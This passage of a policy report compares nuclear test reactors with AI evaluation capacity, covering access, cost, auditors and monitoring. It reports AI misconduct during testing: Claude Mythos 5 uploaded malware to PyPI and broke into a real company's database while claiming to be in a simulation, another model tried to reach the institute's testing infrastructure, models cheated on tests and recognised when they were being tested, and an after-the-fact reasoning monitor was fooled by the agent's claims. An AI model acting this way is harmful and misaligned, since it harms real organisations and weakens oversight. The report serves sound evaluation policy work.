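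Natrium will partly serve as the test reactor for Type 1B fuel. TerraPower asked the NRC to accept small numbers of pins that run beyond the limits for the rest of the core or have advanced features. The lead demonstration assemblies can carry the first Type 1B pins, and lead test assemblies can follow. Because Natrium is a power plant, it will probably show more about how Type 1B behaves in service than about the point at which it fails.

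The Versatile Test Reactor, which could have opened around 2032 at the earliest, would have come too late for the first Natrium core but might have helped with Type 1B fuel. If a Type 1B pin needs eight years in Natrium to reach its intended burnup and the plant starts in 2031, the pin will come out in 2039, and examining it will take more time. At 30 dpa a year, the test reactor could have exposed the cladding to 100 dpa by about 2036, and its operators could have continued the test until a pin failed.

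## Building the capacity to test AI systems

TerraPower could rely on fuel pins that had spent years in a government reactor decades earlier. AI developers can rely far less on past testing, because they replace their best models within months and a new model can behave quite differently from the last one. In 2026, AI testers were short of time, money and access just as governments began asking for more of their work.

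People in the field call such tests evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others check whether it follows its instructions. Many now test agents, which are models that use software tools and work through long tasks without a person guiding each step.

Developers test their own models and also use external evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a young field that includes METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue aims of their own. Governments have also set up testing bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

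### Access and time

A fuel company sends its rods to the test reactor, but an AI developer normally keeps the model on computers it controls, and the evaluator sends it tasks over the internet. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. White-box access covers all the internal workings and lets evaluators retrain the model.

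Deeper access helps because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. An evaluator who sees only the refusal may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. External evaluators often have only black-box access and little information about how the developer trained the model.

Outside evaluators get little time to test AI systems. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote after its first year, allows one to two weeks to run automated tests, check them and report the results. Detailed work by human experts could take several more weeks. On that timetable, evaluators with less than a week can run the automated tests but cannot properly follow up a surprising result.

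Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. These accounts come from evaluators, who have an interest in better access, but Charnock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from published evaluation reports. They also noted that access had improved in some recent cases.

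Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, have its passwords stolen or carry knowledge to a competitor. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, think that poorly understood security risks are holding back the whole field. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms for sensitive documents.

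The terms of access can also weaken an evaluator's independence. When METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. The company redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But the reviewers could work only from the report itself. For a separate investigation of security incidents, Anthropic later gave METR an initial eight weeks, a wide range of records and permission to hear confidential information from employees. A developer can therefore improve access quickly when it chooses to.

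### The price of reliable results

A single test of an agent can be cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of less than $2 each. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks, which are sets of standard tasks.

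Measuring reliability costs much more, because evaluators have to repeat each task. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks in a single run, but on only 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 60 per cent chance of success, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2 per cent. The agent was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run of each could not show.

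The table shows what eight repetitions would cost, using Hugging Face's figures and assuming no discount for repeats.

| Evaluation | What it covers | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, most expensive run | One agent on general tasks | $2,829 | About $22,600 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | About $44,000 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 | About $76,000 |
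| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | About $320,000 |

Rare behaviour is even harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average price, or about $1.4 million at PaperBench's price of roughly $475 a paper.

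Researchers could cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction is a factor of about 3.5. Testing costs are small beside the $50–100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a leading model, but they are large for a university group or a non-profit that wants to test every important release.

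### Staff and public budgets

The US government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version of that work. The administration requested $27 million for 2027.

IFP wants a larger CAISI, and it based its estimate partly on talks with evaluation organisations, which might benefit from more public spending. But the administration's request would also nearly double CAISI's budget. The UK spends a much larger share of its government budget on comparable work, and CAISI would need about $850 million a year to match that share.

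Most of the money would go to staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 and leave nothing for computing. Senior researchers would cost more, because CAISI has to compete with AI companies for them. IFP's formula for the $84 million budget implies just under $6 million for computing, enough for about 18 evaluations the size of the $320,000 example above.

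### Tests that measure the right thing

An expensive test can still be unreliable. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in the original version of one benchmark. In two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected about 40 per cent of runs. More computing power would only have repeated these errors.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios reported that many leading models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, so the scores are little help in telling which models are more dangerous. A harder test can be expensive to write. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a test using serious, unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid.

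Models can also cheat on tests. UK AISI's staff built a monitor to count attempts at cheating, and they treat the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. UK AISI reports that one model, given a cybersecurity task that staff had accidentally made impossible, wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

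### Test facilities need safeguards too

Other attempts did cause harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published its analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests required a model to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the test environments.

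In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing its task. It also believed that none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's environments had been properly isolated.

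UK AISI had a similar incident after deliberately allowing internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, about two months after the institute made the incident public.

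When reactor operators break a fuel rod on purpose, they do it inside a container that holds the debris. Evaluators of dangerous AI models similarly need a secure facility to contain the models they test. Building one takes money and specialist staff, so smaller evaluators may have to use someone else's or avoid the riskiest tests.

### Demand for auditors

On 3 December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also promised to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters story. The agreement followed from a White House accord the companies signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the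 pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Illinois has gone further with a law that will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

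The Illinois auditor will check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, and could do much of that from documents and interviews. But judging whether the company's tests were any good requires people who know how to run such tests. The audits will therefore need the same small group of specialists as the evaluations, and some of them may have to stop testing in order to audit.

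*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop the tests. A government could develop them itself, work with contractors or give grants to outside groups, or AI companies could develop their own. The companies know their models best and can pay the most, but have an obvious conflict of interest. Government staff can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, so they are the natural choice for the most sensitive tests. Grants suit research that every evaluator could use. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation, which could help companies find competent auditors, although an accreditation body would first need to know what good work looks like.

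Ordinary accounting firms could bring experience in checking controls and handling conflicts of interest to the audits, but they would have to recruit AI specialists to meet the Illinois standard. Partnerships between these firms and existing evaluators seem the quickest way to expand capacity, but they cannot give an auditor access that the developer refuses to grant.

### Five lessons from test reactors

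Charnock and colleagues look to other industries in general for ways to protect confidential information. The five lessons below come from the history of Halden, its replacements, the Versatile Test Reactor and Natrium. Applying them to AI is this report's inference, not a finding of the AI researchers named above.

#### Pay for capacity before the rules require it

Idaho's new water loops have been delayed from 2022 to 2028, too late for the first fuels that needed them. The six AI companies gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors. Illinois more realistically left about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first compulsory audits. That time will help only if someone uses it to train staff and improve the tests. Audit fees are unlikely to pay for basic research into testing, because an auditor's competitors would also benefit from the results. Governments are better placed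 to fund it.

Critics of early spending can point to the Versatile Test Reactor, whose supporters struggled to say which companies would use it and when. An AI test could become useless much sooner than a reactor. IFP expects many evaluations to run for years before they need major updates, but Axios' account of outgrown cybersecurity tests suggests that some will need them sooner. That risk is a reason to spend early money on skilled people, secure facilities and research methods, which can serve many tests. It is a weaker reason to wait, because a government that waits until it knows exactly which tests it needs will not have the staff to write them.

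#### Avoid depending on one provider

Halden's customers had few ways to check its results while it was open and few other places to run tests when it closed. The AI incidents in 2026 revealed similar risks. One partner's mistake affected tests of four Claude models, and UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for weeks. A second capable organisation could have continued some of that work or noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet.

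Splitting the work among several evaluators also has drawbacks. Halden was good partly because one experienced team did so much of the testing. If five evaluators share a capped connection to a model for four days, each may learn less than a single evaluator would with the whole connection. Every extra organisation with deep access is also another possible source of leaks. It would make sense to duplicate only the tests that could stop a release, and to leave each of the others to one specialist.

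Adding evaluators also leaves the main dependency in place, because they all need the developer's permission. A company can stop every outside test of an unreleased model at once by withdrawing access. Even Halden's closure had a narrower effect, because fuel companies still owned their samples and could take them to Idaho or Belgium.

#### Share costs and protect independence

The altered results at Halden came from private contracts carried out under financial pressure, not from the joint programme. AI evaluators also face pressure from the companies they assess. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to "stay on their good side" because companies grant access voluntarily. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor may still hope the same company will rehire it next year.

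A common fund could weaken that link. Developers would pay into it, and a body they did not control would choose the evaluators. There is a modest precedent in Illinois, which already requires large developers to share the administrative costs of the state agency that handles their safety reports. Sharing results could also save money. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run nearly the same test, because none of them publishes results in a form the others can use.

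Publishing an AI test's questions can make its scores misleading, because developers may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without improving its general ability. Detailed results from cyber or biological tests could also help an attacker. One possible compromise is to follow Halden's joint project, whose members shared results with one another without publishing everything. Evaluators could share dangerous material only within a similar group and publish their methods, costs and error rates. The group would still need members willing to criticise a developer that helps to fund it.

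#### Preserve data and skills

TerraPower learned new things from fuel that nobody had examined for decades, and investigators at Halden could undo some of the tampering because the raw signals had survived. Old records have already proved useful in AI too. Anthropic found its fourth incident, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million for closer examination and found no other incident as serious. Its researchers could also rerun the models involved from the middle of an incident, which is possible only while a company keeps a working copy of the exact model.

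Charnock and colleagues want external evaluators to have lasting access to particular models so that they can repeat each other's work. This would stop a developer from answering a bad result by saying that the model has since changed.

But old AI results lose value faster than old reactor results. HT9 steel made today can closely match HT9 from the 1980s, whereas a new AI model may share little with one from two years ago except its name. Storing powerful models and millions of transcripts also creates a target for thieves and may raise privacy problems. The most useful records to keep are probably those that let researchers compare a test's predictions with the model's later behavior. They would show which kinds of test give good warnings, which could remain useful for later models. The skills of experienced staff, like those IFE kept after Halden closed, could also remain useful.

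#### Treat monitoring after release as weaker evidence

Natrium's surveillance programme can catch slow damage to the fuel but gives little warning of a sudden accident. By analogy, a company should not release a poorly tested model assuming it will notice any problems later. Monitoring an AI agent usually means having another model read its actions and reasoning and raise an alarm or block a step. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of these methods as new, with poorly understood limits. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

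When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its incidents, one type, which checks an agent's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack. The agent's claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to judge that nobody was in danger.

The same incidents also provide the best argument against this lesson. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of such serious misbehaviour either. Its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on it. A nuclear operator has nothing comparable for a cladding tube that is about to burst. Real use also covers far more situations than any set of tests, and those situations are not staged.

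The lesson therefore applies only partly to AI. It applies best when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because anyone can then run a copy without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, good live monitoring may reveal as much as another week of testing. Monitoring should also start before release. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models, and the 2026 incidents all happened during tests.

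### Where the comparison fails

A shortage of AI testing capacity is easier to fix than a shortage of test reactors, at least where money is the obstacle. France approved the Jules Horowitz Reactor in 2004 and expects to start it in 2032, while an evaluator with enough money can rent computers almost immediately. Even the most expensive evaluation in the table above costs less than one day of recent construction spending on the reactor. Training experts and designing valid tests take longer than renting computers, though nothing suggests that they need decades.

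AI development, however, moves too fast for tests to be planned years ahead. Anthropic was testing Mythos 5.1 by September 2026, two months after the incident with Mythos 5 at UK AISI, and had published safety results for Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. An AI programme that planned its work in three-year terms, as FIDES-II does for reactor experiments, would still be testing models that most users had abandoned. Evaluators need standing teams and agreements that let them start as soon as a new model is ready.

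A lack of evidence also constrains AI developers less than reactor developers. TerraPower had to limit the life of its fuel because it could not prove that a longer life was safe. For AI, the White House accord is voluntary, and the Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An AI developer can therefore often release a model despite a gap in the evidence that would have delayed a reactor or limited its performance. As a result, AI companies have less reason to pay for better tests, and a shortage of testing capacity could last even though it would be cheap to fix.

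AI evaluators also know much less than fuel engineers about how far they can extend their results. A fuel engineer can state the range of temperatures, power levels and doses that a test covered, and a regulator can compare that range with the conditions in the plant. Nobody has an equally clear list of the conditions that matter for an AI agent. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave a model mixed signs of whether the setting was real and a task with no permitted solution. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. In its first year, UK AISI thought the science of evaluation was too young for an evaluator to certify a model as safe.

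The deepest difference between testing reactor materials and testing AI is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a steel tube swells by the same amount whether or not anyone measures it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

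Without that information, good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, because the model might act differently in real use. Bad behaviour is more informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the people as simulated. In Anthropic's later simulations of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent, but always after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about assuming that the newer models would also be safer outside the test.
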